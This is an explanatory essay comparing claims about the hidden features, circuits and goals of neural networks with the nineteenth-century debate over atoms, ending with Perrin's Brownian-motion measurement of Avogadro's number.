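# When to accept theoretical claims about the insides of AI systems before they can be checked directly

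## What is unobserved inside a neural network, and what it means to accept a claim about it

A posit is an entity, quantity or mechanism that a scientific theory introduces to explain observations. Atoms, genes and neutrinos all began as posits. Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image generators, now use posits too. They explain what a network does by the features it detects, the circuits it runs or the goals it has acquired, none of which appears as a labelled part of the program. The field that looks for them, mechanistic interpretability, also has a practical aim. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the hope that understanding how a model works inside will help people detect and control dangerous behaviour.

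Theory-first posits come from theoretical argument before any method exists to check them directly. For example, Wolfgang Pauli proposed the neutrino in 1930 because energy seemed to vanish in one kind of radioactive decay, but physicists did not detect one until 1956. Direct verification detects or measures the posited thing itself, rather than testing its distant consequences. People disagree about where to draw the line between the two. The 1956 experiment registered flashes of light from reactions that neutrinos had set off, and a strict judge could count those flashes as consequences too.

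A claim can be accepted to different degrees. Pursuing it means treating it as worth working on, relying on it means treating it as safe enough to act on for a stated purpose, and believing it means holding it true. Suppose a damp patch appears on the ceiling under a bathroom. A plumber who thinks there is a one-in-four chance that a cracked pipe is the cause has good reason to pursue that claim by fetching a moisture meter. If the family stops using the shower and the patch dries, they can rely on the claim to keep the ceiling dry, even though a worn seal around the shower tray would have produced the same patch and the same cure. They can't yet rely on it to order a new pipe. Someone who believes the claim holds that the pipe really is cracked, which could be checked by lifting the floorboards.

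### Weights and activations

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple steps. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total, often after an adjustment such as replacing a negative total with zero. With weights 2 and −1, a neuron turns the inputs 3 and 4 into 2. For the inputs 1 and 4, the total is −2, so the neuron passes on 0. The number a neuron passes on is called its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer serve as inputs to the next. After training, the weights stay the same, while the activations change with the network's input.

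A language model takes text as input. Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* describes how the model splits the user's words into chunks called tokens, turns the tokens into numbers, and passes the numbers through its layers, the last of which produces one more token. This cycle then repeats.

Programmers decide how many layers a neural network has and how it learns, but an automatic procedure sets the weights, adjusting them little by little to reduce the network's errors on example data. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) distinguish the architecture that people specify from the structure that emerges in training. Interpretability researchers study the learned structure.

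Anyone who has a model's weights can read all of this exactly. Outsiders usually cannot do so for a company's closed models, but that barrier is commercial. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) note in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight, activation and training step, and they say the obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than opacity. Researchers can also set any activation to any value, rerun the calculation and see what changes.

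### Why exact access is not enough

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the features of a network to subatomic particles. They argue that the variables that matter in a network's computation are generally "unseen entities that we must posit and discover", rather than its neurons or weights. They acknowledge that this is odd, and compare an interpretability researcher to a physicist who already knows all the fundamental particles and forces, and can measure and move each atom at will, but still does not understand the system.

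The comparison with atoms is right about the form of the explanation, since in both cases people explain something they see by something they do not. But scientists argued over atoms through much of the nineteenth century, when no instrument could register a single one. Better instruments could help a chemist with that problem. Interpretability researchers already have exact readings of a network's activations, so more decimal places would not help them. They lack the correct description of those activations. Kästner and Crook use a definition of opacity from the philosopher Paul Humphreys that fits this situation: a system is opaque to someone who lacks knowledge of the elements that matter for that person's purposes. A network can be opaque in this sense even when all its numbers are visible.

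Unlike a physicist looking for a particle, an interpretability researcher has nothing further to detect. Directly verifying a claim about a neural network therefore has to mean showing that one description of its numbers is better than the rival descriptions.

Researchers can change their description of a neuron even when its activations stay the same. InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, has a neuron that fires for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and for years researchers took it as proof that networks mix unrelated concepts. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire now describes it as a detector of pointed, V-shaped contours. It also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes suppress it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports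 that Cammarata interpreted 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL in 2023, and that in October 2026 he judged about 70% of a random sample of 500 to have one main meaning. The tools had improved, but the two figures also measure different things. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, a dispute that is not settled by both men having access to the same exact activations.

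### Identifiability

Statisticians have a name for the condition that is missing. A problem is identifiable when the available data fit only one setting of the unknowns, so that the answer can in principle be recovered. Suppose two unknown numbers satisfy

x + y = 10
x − y = 2

Only x = 6 and y = 4 satisfy both equations, so the pair is identifiable. If the second equation were 2x + 2y = 20 instead, there would still be two exact equations, but the second would only repeat the first, and 7 and 3 would fit as well as 6 and 4. More data of the same sort, such as 3x + 3y = 30, would not help.

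Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to explanations of neural networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a tiny network, with two layers of three neurons between input and output, to compute the logical function XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to compute XOR. A procedure can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it can check separately for "first without second" and "second without first" and give 1 if it finds either.

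Because the network was so small, the researchers could list every sub-network and run each one alone. They found 85 that reproduced XOR perfectly. On average, the neurons in each could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 different ways, giving about 45,500 explanations in total. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm's steps required. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total. Most of these explanations are incompatible with one another.

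This network is far smaller than a chatbot, and it isn't obvious whether a larger model would have more or fewer competing explanations. When the team widened the two layers from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. But when they trained one network on several logical functions at once, the number fell, at least up to four functions, and large models learn a great many tasks. More recently, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examined pre-trained language models from three families and reported that different groups of neurons can each suffice for the same answer. Such alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and rarer when it was high.

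Different explanations of the same network do not always conflict. A biologist can describe the same animal as organs, cells or molecules without contradiction, and Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers should likewise stop assuming that each network has one true decomposition. They consider a decomposition good if it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that there is a single target, the computation that the network actually carries out, and that an explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps, as well as its outputs, match the network's own.

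Neither position fully explains away the XOR result. Méloux and colleagues counted explanations as rivals only when they shared a goal and a method of simplification, so the rivals don't just describe different levels, as accounts of organs and cells do. The accepted explanations had also passed tests on intermediate steps, though looser ones than Ayonrinde and Jaburi have in mind. The choice between the two positions affects what it means to believe in a feature. This is much like believing in an atom if there is one true decomposition, but closer to believing that a map is accurate for its purpose if there are many good ones.

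### Four kinds of claim

Claims about a network's insides differ in how far they go beyond the numbers. Those that go least far are about features, variables that the network is said to compute and use. One such claim is that a certain pattern of activations tracks whether the text is about the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers often take the pattern to be a direction, meaning a mix of many neurons' activations in fixed proportions. They moved from neurons to directions partly because of superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. If each concept used a pair of neurons, for example, 100 neurons would provide 4,950 pairs. Williams and colleagues warn that the word "feature" sometimes means the internal pattern and sometimes the outside thing that the pattern stands for. The Golden Gate Bridge claim could be wrong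 about either, since the pattern may not be a real unit of the computation, or it may be a unit that stands for suspension bridges in general.

A circuit is a set of connected parts said to carry out one identifiable computation. For example, a language model given "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave the change to" will usually continue with "Anna". A circuit claim would be that certain components find the name that has appeared only once and copy it to the end. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work that traced this kind of completion to a set of interacting attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the text. For a circuit claim to be true, it must be right about both the features and how they act on one another.

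Claims that a network has a model of the world are further from direct observation. An example is the claim that a network trained only on lists of chess moves represents where each piece stands. Such a claim has to fit something outside the network as well as the network itself. There is usually a more modest rival claim, that the network has learned patterns in the lists, or in the words, without representing what they are about. Kästner and Crook argue that whether language models represent the world depends on empirical questions about their internal structure, which fluent output alone can't answer.

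The claims furthest from direct observation are about search and goals. Search means that a network internally compares possible courses of action and selects one, and a goal is whatever that selection consistently favours. A modest example is a finding by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported by Inc. Russia: when Claude writes verse, it picks rhyming words in advance and builds the line towards them. This is evidence of planning, but not yet of comparing alternatives. The claim that a model has a goal of its own goes further still, because it covers what the model would do in situations that nobody has tried.

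### The tools

A probe is a simple test for whether a network's activations contain some piece of information. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an example with three neurons, whose average activations over many texts about cats, 0.8, 0 and 0.35, define a "cat direction". A new text's score is the sum of its three activations, each multiplied by the corresponding average, so activations of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.3 score 0.665, while 0, 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.035. A high score shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, but not that the network uses it. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *Use and usability*, since an internal state may carry useful information in a usable format and still have no effect on what the system does.

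Researchers must know what to look for before they use a probe, but not before they use a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network, trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned list, and researchers read the items as features. For example, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses SAEs that allow 32 items at a time from a list 64 times as long as the set of activations. The limit on items forces the SAE to find recurring patterns, but it doesn't guarantee a unique set of features, and a longer list can split one feature into several narrower ones.

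In an intervention, researchers change an internal activation and observe the effect on the output. They may set a component's activation to zero (ablation), replace it with the component's activation on another input (patching), or push the activations along a chosen direction (steering). If the output changes, the component matters to it, but Hu and colleagues point out that the same change may fit several accounts of what the component does.

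A random-weight control tests whether a method finds structure even in a network that has learned nothing. Researchers run the method on a network with random weights and compare the results with those from the trained network. If the results are similar, as they were in many of Heap and colleagues' tests of autoencoders, a good score alone does not show that the method has found something the network learned.

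### Three views on acceptance

Few people object to pursuing a theoretical claim that might explain something, but they disagree about when to rely on it and when to believe it. Some philosophers and scientists hold that belief should wait until measurements tightly constrain the claim, however well the surrounding theory performs. Others would believe it sooner, once it explains so much that its success would be a miracle if it were not at least roughly true. Still others would use it for prediction and control as long as it works, without deciding whether it is true.

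## What the evidence for atoms supported before 1905

Claims about atoms are the best-studied example of claims that scientists had to judge before they could check them directly. The English chemist John Dalton published his atomic theory in 1808, and scientists argued over it for about a hundred years. In *Molecules* (1873), the physicist James Clerk Maxwell could still write that "no one has ever seen or handled a single molecule" (the smallest portion of a substance, usually several atoms bound together). Meanwhile, chemists and physicists measured weights, volumes and heats, and worked out from them what atoms would have to be like. They could determine some properties of atoms this way early on, but others stayed open for decades.

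### Dalton and the missing formulas

Dalton held that each element consists of atoms that all have the same weight, and that the smallest part of a compound is a fixed combination of atoms. Three laws about weights follow:

- A compound always contains its elements in the same proportion. Water has 8 grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen.
- If two elements form several compounds, the amounts of one that combine with a fixed amount of the other are in simple whole-number ratios. Three grams of carbon combine with 4 grams of oxygen in carbon monoxide and with 8 grams in carbon dioxide.
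- The amounts of two elements that combine with a third also give the proportion in which they combine with each other, or a simple multiple of it. One gram of hydrogen combines with 8 grams of oxygen in water and with 3 grams of carbon in marsh gas (methane), and carbon dioxide has 3 grams of carbon to 8 of oxygen.

Chemists knew the law of constant proportions before Dalton wrote. He predicted the law of multiple proportions, and experiments soon confirmed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism from the 17th to the 20th Century* suggests that Dalton's theory was the first that let chemists work out a property of atoms, their relative weight, from laboratory measurements.

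However, atomic weights were not identifiable from weighing alone. Water contains 8 times as much oxygen as hydrogen by weight. If a water molecule contains one atom of each element (HO in modern notation), an oxygen atom weighs 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom, so oxygen's atomic weight is 8 if hydrogen's is 1. If water is H₂O, an oxygen atom weighs 8 times as much as two hydrogen atoms together, so its atomic weight is 16. Both answers fit the measurement exactly, and nothing then known showed which was right. Chemists could have calculated the atomic weight from the formula, or the formula from the atomic weight, but they knew neither.

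Dalton got round this with a rule of simplicity. In his 1808 book, as excerpted in Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms*, he told chemists to presume that two elements with only one known compound combine atom for atom. He therefore took water to be HO, and because his figures put the mass ratio of oxygen to hydrogen at about 7 to 1, he gave oxygen an atomic weight of 7.

Dalton had no evidence for the rule, and when two elements formed two compounds, it allowed more than one answer. He took the two oxides of carbon to be CO and CO₂, which gives carbon an atomic weight of 12 if oxygen's is 16. The formulas C₂O and CO fit the same measurements and are just as simple, but they give carbon a weight of 6. *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers* (van Fraassen, 2008) quotes the chemist William Hyde Wollaston, who complained in 1814 that the decision in cases like this one "is purely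 theoretical".

Jöns Jacob Berzelius, the Swedish chemist who introduced chemical formulas, raised the more basic objection that the formulas did not need atoms. A chemist could read H₂O as two standard portions of hydrogen and one of oxygen, and lose nothing that the chemistry of the time could test. Dalton argued that without atoms it would be a mystery why all three laws held. He did have an explanation where his critics had none, but as Berzelius pointed out, the only evidence for it was the laws it explained. Berzelius still went on to develop an electrical theory of how atoms combine. In this report's terms, he pursued a claim that he thought the evidence did not yet establish.

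### Two more constraints

In 1809 Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac reported that gases react in simple proportions by volume. For example, two volumes of hydrogen and one of oxygen make two volumes of steam. Amedeo Avogadro proposed in 1811 that equal volumes of any gases, at the same temperature and pressure, contain equal numbers of molecules. If so, chemists could compare the weights of molecules by comparing gas densities, and the numbers of molecules by comparing volumes. Avogadro concluded that water contains two parts of hydrogen to one of oxygen, and that oxygen is about 15 times as heavy as hydrogen. Dalton's formula for water would have given 7½ from the same data.

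One volume of oxygen makes two volumes of steam, so if equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of molecules, as Avogadro proposed, there must be twice as many water molecules as there were oxygen molecules. Every water molecule contains oxygen, so each oxygen molecule must have split in two. Avogadro therefore supposed that the molecules of gaseous elements consist of several atoms joined together. Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms*, in its chapter on Avogadro, explains why this seemed absurd to many chemists, including Dalton. If oxygen atoms attract each other, they should all clump into a liquid or solid, and if they repel each other, they should never form pairs. Nobody had direct evidence for the pairs, which Avogadro had introduced to make his hypothesis fit the measured volumes.

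In *Recherches sur quelques points importants de la Théorie de la Chaleur* (1819), Petit and Dulong admitted that ideas based on the laws of proportion were arbitrary in several points but denied that they were sterile. They offered a constraint on the atomic weights of solids by proposing that every atom of every element needs the same amount of heat to warm by one degree. A gram of an element with heavy atoms contains fewer atoms, so it should need less heat. As Giunta (2003) explains in *Dulong & Petit law*, an element's specific heat (the heat that warms one gram by one degree) multiplied by its atomic weight should then be nearly the same for all elements. Chemists could use this rule to choose between two candidate weights when one was double the other. But according to a MacTutor biography of Petit, the evidence for the law was inadequate and its exactness was in doubt from the start.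 Chemists also needed to know some atomic weights already to test it.

### Dumas's vapours

By about 1830 chemists could estimate an atomic weight from the density of a gas, from specific heat or from the shape of crystals. The crystal method relied on Eilhard Mitscherlich's finding that compounds with similar formulas tend to crystallise alike. Jean-Baptiste Dumas had devised a simple way to measure the density of vapours, and he recalled in *Dissertation sur la densité de la vapeur de quelques corps simples* (1832) that he had expected to use it more to confirm the accepted weights than to discover anything new.

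Iodine behaved as Dumas expected, but mercury and sulphur did not. The density of mercury vapour implied an atomic weight a quarter of Berzelius's value. Dumas expected sulphur vapour to be about 2.2 times as dense as air, because sulphur resembles oxygen chemically. He measured 6.57, 6.51 and then 6.617, almost exactly three times the expected value. At first he did not dare to publish. He ruled out hydrogen in the sulphur as the cause. But sulphur's specific heat agreed with the old atomic weight, so he concluded that either the vapour was three times too dense or the heat capacity was three times too large.

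The mistake was to assume, as Dumas and Avogadro both did, that the molecules of gaseous elements contain two atoms. Le Moyne College's *Dumas vapor density* points out that Dumas's sulphur results correspond to molecules of six atoms on average, which nobody at the time expected or accepted. Dumas came close to the answer when he asked whether sulphur's atoms might group together before it boiled. But he had no independent way to count the atoms in a molecule, so he could not tell whether the two-atom assumption, Avogadro's hypothesis or the law of specific heats was wrong.

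In an 1836 lecture, Dumas said that if he had his way he would "erase the word 'atom' from science", because it went beyond experiment. Philosophers have often quoted this as a rejection of everything unobservable. Van Fraassen also quotes the sentence before it, in which Dumas said he was convinced that what chemists called atoms were really groups of molecules. Dumas was still making claims about invisible particles, and on this reading he was objecting that measurements could not settle their weights.

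### What Cannizzaro restored

Chemists still had no agreed set of atomic weights when Stanislao Cannizzaro, who taught in Genoa, published an outline of his chemistry course in 1858, according to the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign's *From Alchemy to Chemistry*. Cannizzaro kept Avogadro's hypothesis but did not assume that all elements have two-atom molecules. He took as many gaseous compounds of an element as he could, used their densities to weigh their molecules, and worked out how much of each molecule's weight the element supplied. His figures for carbon, with the hydrogen atom as 1, included these:

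| Compound | Weight of the molecule | Carbon in it |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | 28 | 12 |
| Carbon dioxide | 44 | 12 |
| Marsh gas | 16 | 12 |
| Ethylene | 28 | 24 |
| Propylene | 42 | 36 |
| Ether | 74 | 48 |

Every amount of carbon is a multiple of 12, so Cannizzaro took 12 as the weight of the carbon atom. A new compound with only 6 parts of carbon would have proved him wrong, but each new compound that fit the pattern made the figure more likely to be right. The same method gives 16 for oxygen, which makes water H₂O.

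The method also cleared up the puzzle about mercury. Each molecule of mercury's two chlorides contains 200 parts of mercury. A molecule of mercury vapour contains the same amount, so it must be a single atom. Specific heats separately supported an atomic weight of 200. Multiplying mercury's specific heat by 200 gives 6.48, close to the corresponding values of 6.87 for iodine and 6.75 for solid bromine, whereas an atomic weight of 100 would give only 3.24. Chemists could now use Dumas's results to find how many atoms each vapour's molecules contain, so those results no longer counted against Avogadro. Gas densities and specific heats, which had seemed to conflict, now showed concordance by leading to the same weights.

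In 1860 chemists met at Karlsruhe to discuss the problem. The encyclopedia entry *Cannizzaro, Stanislao* reports that they took no vote on the new weights, though Dmitri Mendeleev, who attended, recalled that the great majority sided with Cannizzaro. A friend of Cannizzaro's handed out copies of the course outline, which won over many of those present.

Organic chemists had meanwhile found another way to determine formulas almost uniquely. For example, the simplest formula for acetic acid is CH₂O, but chemists could replace its hydrogen with chlorine in separate steps, which made sense only if the molecule had four hydrogen atoms, as in C₂H₄O₂. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that by 1860 there was enough evidence of this kind to settle formulas by chemical means.

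All these weights were relative, so still nobody knew what a single atom weighed. Cannizzaro used to ask his students to imagine that half a hydrogen molecule weighed a millionth of a milligram, then explained that the real figure could not be known. A sceptic could also still read every formula as Berzelius had, as a statement about portions of each element.

### The kinetic theory of gases

Physicists gave a different kind of argument. In the kinetic theory, which Rudolf Clausius, Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann developed from the 1850s on, a gas is a vast number of molecules that fly about and collide. Its pressure comes from their impacts on the walls of the container. For a thin gas, the theory gives

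pV = ⅓Mc²

where p is the pressure, V the volume, M the total mass of the gas and c² the average squared speed of its molecules. Everything except c can be measured, so the equation gives the speed. Maxwell, in *On the Dynamical Evidence of the Molecular Constitution of Bodies* (1875), put it at 461 metres per second for oxygen at 0 °C and 1,844 for hydrogen. These are theory-mediated measurements, since someone who rejects the theory has no reason to regard the numbers as speeds.

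Maxwell also derived Avogadro's hypothesis. He argued that in two gases at the same temperature, the average molecule has the same energy of motion. If the pressures are also equal, each litre contains the same total energy of motion, and therefore the same number of molecules. Chemists had assumed this to make sense of their reactions, and Maxwell deduced it from mechanics. The theory also made the surprising prediction that the viscosity of a gas (its resistance to flow) does not depend on its density, and experiments confirmed it. Berzelius's way out was not available here, because these explanations required moving molecules.

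The theory failed on heat. Warming a gas in a rigid container takes a certain amount of heat. Warming it equally at constant pressure takes more, because the gas also expands and pushes against its surroundings. According to the theory, energy is shared equally among all the independent ways in which a molecule can move. If there are n of these, the ratio of the two amounts of heat is

(n + 2) / n

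where the 2 comes from the work of expansion. A perfectly smooth ball that moves in three dimensions and never spins has n = 3, and the ratio is 5/3, or about 1.67. A rigid body that can also turn about three axes has n = 6, which gives 1.33. The measured value for air and several other gases was about 1.4, which would require n to be 4.9.

A dumb-bell molecule that cannot spin about its long axis has n = 5, which gives a predicted ratio of 1.4. But each gas gives off light of particular colours, which convinced Maxwell that molecules also vibrate. Each extra kind of motion raises n and lowers the predicted ratio further, so making the model more realistic worsened its fit with the measurements.

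In 1860, van Fraassen reports, Maxwell concluded that this failure "overturns the whole hypothesis", however satisfactory the other results might be. He was less drastic in his 1875 lecture, where he called it the greatest difficulty that the molecular theory had yet met and concluded that something essential was missing from the theory of molecular collisions. In the same lecture, he described the explanation of the gas laws as complete. In 1876, August Kundt and Emil Warburg strengthened the case for the theory by measuring a ratio of 1.67 for mercury vapour, whose molecules are single atoms. Maxwell was right about the molecules, but he wrongly assumed that they obey classical mechanics. The missing piece was quantum theory, in which most vibrations take up very little energy at ordinary temperatures.

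### The objectors and Boltzmann

Atoms still had eminent opponents in the 1890s, including the physicists Ernst Mach and Pierre Duhem and the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald. Bigg (2008), in *Evident atoms*, describes opposition to atoms as widespread among French physical scientists as late as 1903.

Duhem updated Berzelius's argument, maintaining that the whole logic of chemical formulas, including their great success in organic chemistry, did not depend on atoms and gave no support to them. Many organic chemists had made productive use of formulas in which carbon weighed 6, which supports his view. Atomists had better evidence from pairs of substances whose crystals are mirror images and which rotate polarised light in opposite directions. They explained that the atoms in the two substances' molecules were arranged as mirror images. Duhem and Ostwald accepted that some underlying structure was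 responsible but would not say that it consisted of atoms arranged in space. Their position was defensible because no theory yet connected the arrangement of atoms with chemical properties.

Ostwald argued partly from the success of thermodynamics, the science of heat and energy, which needs no assumptions about what matter is made of. From the 1870s it was solving problems that had defeated atomists. Chemists could use it to predict in which direction a reaction would go, whereas Dalton's followers assumed that atoms combined in whatever way the measurements required. In 1895 Ostwald also argued that mechanics conflicted with the second law of thermodynamics, by which heat flows by itself only from hot bodies to cold ones. The laws of mechanics work equally well in reverse, so in a purely mechanical world, he argued, a tree could turn back into a seed.

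Mach objected more generally that atoms were mental tools for organising facts, useful for a time but best replaced by something closer to experience. He also complained that physicists gave atoms properties that contradict those of every observed body. Perfect hardness is an example, since everything people can handle gives way a little. Mach's argument would have applied even if the kinetic theory had fitted every measurement, so better data of the same kind could not have answered it.

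Boltzmann replied to Ostwald's point about time by treating the second law as a matter of probability, as Maxwell had. For example, if 100 molecules move at random in a box, the chance of finding them all in the left half at a given moment is about 1 in 10³⁰. A real gas has so many more molecules that nobody would ever see this happen. Boltzmann's reply was correct, but critics could regard it as an excuse because nobody had observed a violation of the second law.

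Boltzmann also argued that physics without atoms went beyond experience too, because its equations treated matter as perfectly continuous. Maxwell had made a related complaint in *On the Dynamical Theory of Gases* (1866), that the properties of continuous matter "may be affirmed dogmatically, but cannot be explained mathematically". By 1898 Boltzmann felt so isolated that he wrote down the hardest parts of his theory to save later physicists from having to rediscover them. He was asking for the theory to be kept alive, which is a case for pursuing it even without sharing his belief in it.

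Better support for atoms came from new links between phenomena. A dissolved substance lowers the freezing point of water by an amount that depends on how many molecules are present, whatever the substance. It also pushes on a membrane that holds it back, with the same pressure it would have as a gas in the same space. Ostwald could accept both results by treating molecular weights as numbers taken from formulas. His position was harder to maintain for salts, which in water behave as if each unit had broken into several pieces. Atomists identified these pieces with ions, the charged atoms they already used to explain how solutions conduct electricity. Physicists also estimated the speeds of molecules from the width of the lines in a gas's spectrum, and the results agreed with speeds calculated from diffusion. Coko's *Controlling the Invisible* recounts that by the end of the century, scientists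 recognised molecular motion as the most probable cause of the constant jiggling of tiny particles in liquids.

### Prejudice or sound science?

Historians and philosophers disagree about why the opposition lasted so long. Van Fraassen quotes the historian Stephen Brush, who concluded in 1976 that criticism of the kinetic theory came mainly from "a general philosophical reaction against mechanistic or 'materialistic' science", rather than from technical problems such as specific heats. John Nyhof also held that the critics had a philosophical prejudice against admitting unobservable things.

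Peter Clark defended the sceptics. He thought scientists had good reason to prefer thermodynamics, because it was advancing quickly in the late nineteenth century while the kinetic theory had largely stopped producing new results. Penelope Maddy also considers the dispute scientific, but for a different reason. She argues that all sides agreed atomic theory fitted the observations, and that the sceptics were waiting for a test that could show whether atoms were real.

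Van Fraassen agrees that the objections were scientific but rejects Maddy's version of the history. The kinetic theory did not fit the observations, as the specific heats showed, and different calculations of how far a molecule travels between collisions disagreed. He also points out that Ostwald's own programme relied on unobservable forms of energy, so a ban on the unobservable can't have divided the two camps. Even Max Planck, who openly believed in a reality behind the phenomena, severely criticised the kinetic theory in the 1890s. In van Fraassen's view, both camps were being asked for a way to tie their theoretical quantities to measurement.

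Clark and van Fraassen have the better case on the kinetic theory. The theory failed to account for specific heats, its greatest champion had called that failure potentially fatal, and the failure would have been just as serious if every critic had been prejudiced. Brush's explanation works better for Mach, whose objection did not depend on any anomaly. It works less well for Ostwald, who accepted atoms after Jean Perrin's experiments of 1908 and so cannot have held on principle that no evidence could establish their existence.

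### What the evidence supported in 1860 and 1895

In 1860 chemists had good reason to rely on chemical atoms, using the new atomic weights and formulas to work out what a compound contained and which other compounds to look for. The evidence did not yet require them to believe that atoms existed, because they could still interpret every chemical result as a fact about the portions in which elements combine.

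By 1895 that reading had become hard to defend. Gas densities, freezing points, electrical conduction and the rotation of light all fitted one set of weights and structures, and a chemist who rejected atoms had to accept each agreement as a separate fact. This was good evidence that elements come in discrete units with the accepted relative weights. The size and number of those units were much less certain, since physicists had only rough estimates. Someone who thinks belief should wait until such quantities are firmly measured would at most have relied on atomic theory without believing it.

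In 1860, the mechanical model of molecules, as small bodies that obey Newton's laws and share energy equally among all their motions, was only worth pursuing. Its prediction about viscosity still lacked a good test, and Maxwell already knew that it gave the wrong specific heats. By 1895, physicists could rely on the model for the pressure, diffusion and viscosity of gases, but not for their specific heats. They had no good reason to believe the whole model, since adding the vibrations that spectra seemed to require made its predictions of specific heats worse. The narrower claim that gases consist of molecules in rapid motion had far better support, because the successful predictions depended on it, while the failed one also assumed that energy is shared equally among all the molecules' motions, including rotation and vibration.

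## How Perrin measured molecules he could not see

In 1908 Jean Perrin, a physical chemist at the Sorbonne, used a microscope, a centrifuge and yellow watercolour paint to measure how many molecules a given amount of matter contains.

Avogadro's number, N, is the number of molecules in a gram-molecule (now called a mole) of any substance. A gram-molecule is the molecular weight in grams, such as 2 grams of hydrogen or 18 grams of water. Chemists already knew the relative weights of molecules, so a value for N would give them all the absolute weights. A water molecule, for example, weighs 18/N grams. The viscosity of gases gave N as about 62 × 10²², but Perrin thought that estimates from the theory of gases could be wrong by 30 or 40 per cent. The modern value is 60.2 × 10²².

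Perrin studied Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid, which the botanist Robert Brown described in 1827. If molecules cause this motion by striking each particle unevenly from all sides, then the particle links the visible and molecular scales, because it is big enough to see and weigh but small enough for molecules to move. Perrin treated each particle as a giant molecule and tested whether it obeyed the gas laws.

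### Grains that thin out like air

Air is thinner on a mountain than at sea level because gravity pulls its molecules down while their motion scatters them. Grains suspended in water should thin out the same way, but over a much smaller height, because each grain is much heavier than a molecule.

To find the law, take a thin slice of liquid with thickness dh and n grains in each unit of volume. The grains exert a pressure of ⅔nW, as gas molecules would, where W is a grain's average energy of motion. Since there are more grains below the slice than above it, the pressure pushes the slice's grains upwards. Once the grains have settled into a steady arrangement, this push balances their weight, less the buoyancy of the water:

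−⅔W dn = nφ(Δ − δ)g dh

Here φ is the volume of a grain, Δ its density, δ the density of water and g the acceleration due to gravity. Adding up the slices over a height h gives

⅔W ln(n₀/n) = φ(Δ − δ)gh

where n₀ is the concentration at the bottom and n the concentration at the top. Perrin could measure everything in this equation except W, so the grains gave him W. According to the kinetic theory, a molecule's average energy of motion is 3RT/2N, where R is the gas constant and T the absolute temperature. If a grain has the same average energy as a molecule, the equation becomes

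n = n₀ exp[−Nφ(Δ − δ)gh / RT]

Every equal step upwards should therefore reduce the concentration by the same factor, and the size of the factor gives N.

Perrin needed grains that were nearly identical. He rubbed gamboge, a pigment made from tree sap, under water to get a suspension of tiny spheres, then sorted them by size in a centrifuge. A kilogram of gamboge and several months of work yielded a few tenths of a gram of usable grains (Perrin, 1916, *Atoms*, translated from the French book of 1913).

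Perrin put a drop in a cell a tenth of a millimetre deep and focused the microscope on one thin layer at a time. He could not count hundreds of moving grains, so he looked through a pinhole that showed no more than five or six, and at regular intervals he wrote down how many he saw. In *Brownian Movement and Molecular Reality*, Perrin (1910) prints 50 such readings from each of two levels 30 micrometres apart, which total 106 grains at the lower level and 46 at the upper. Microbes sometimes got into the cell and stirred the grains. If Perrin waited two or three days for the microbes to starve, the grains returned to exactly the same arrangement as before.

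In one of his most careful series, he counted 13,000 grains at four levels, each 30 micrometres above the last. The concentrations were in the proportions 100, 47, 22.6 and 12, while an exact exponential would give 100, 48, 23 and 11.1. The concentration of grains fell by roughly half at each level, whereas air thins by half over a height of about 6 kilometres.

The value of N follows from the top and bottom levels:

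- A grain with a radius of 0.212 micrometres has a volume of 3.99 × 10⁻²⁰ cubic metres.
- Gamboge is 206.7 kilograms per cubic metre denser than water, so the grain's weight in water is 8.09 × 10⁻¹⁷ newtons.
- Raising it by 90 micrometres takes 7.28 × 10⁻²¹ joules.
- At 20 °C, RT is 2,436 joules per gram-molecule, and ln(100/12) is 2.12.

N = (2,436 × 2.12) / (7.28 × 10⁻²¹) = 70.9 × 10²²

Perrin got N = 70.5 × 10²² from the series as a whole. Neighbouring levels taken in pairs give anything from 64 to 76, which shows why he needed so many grains. He also changed the material of the grains, multiplied their volume by up to 50, and replaced the water with a mixture of glycerine and a little water that was 125 times as viscous. The grains were lighter than this mixture, so they gathered at the top. N stayed between 65 and 72 across these changes. A later series, with 17,000 larger and more uniform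 grains, gave 68.2.

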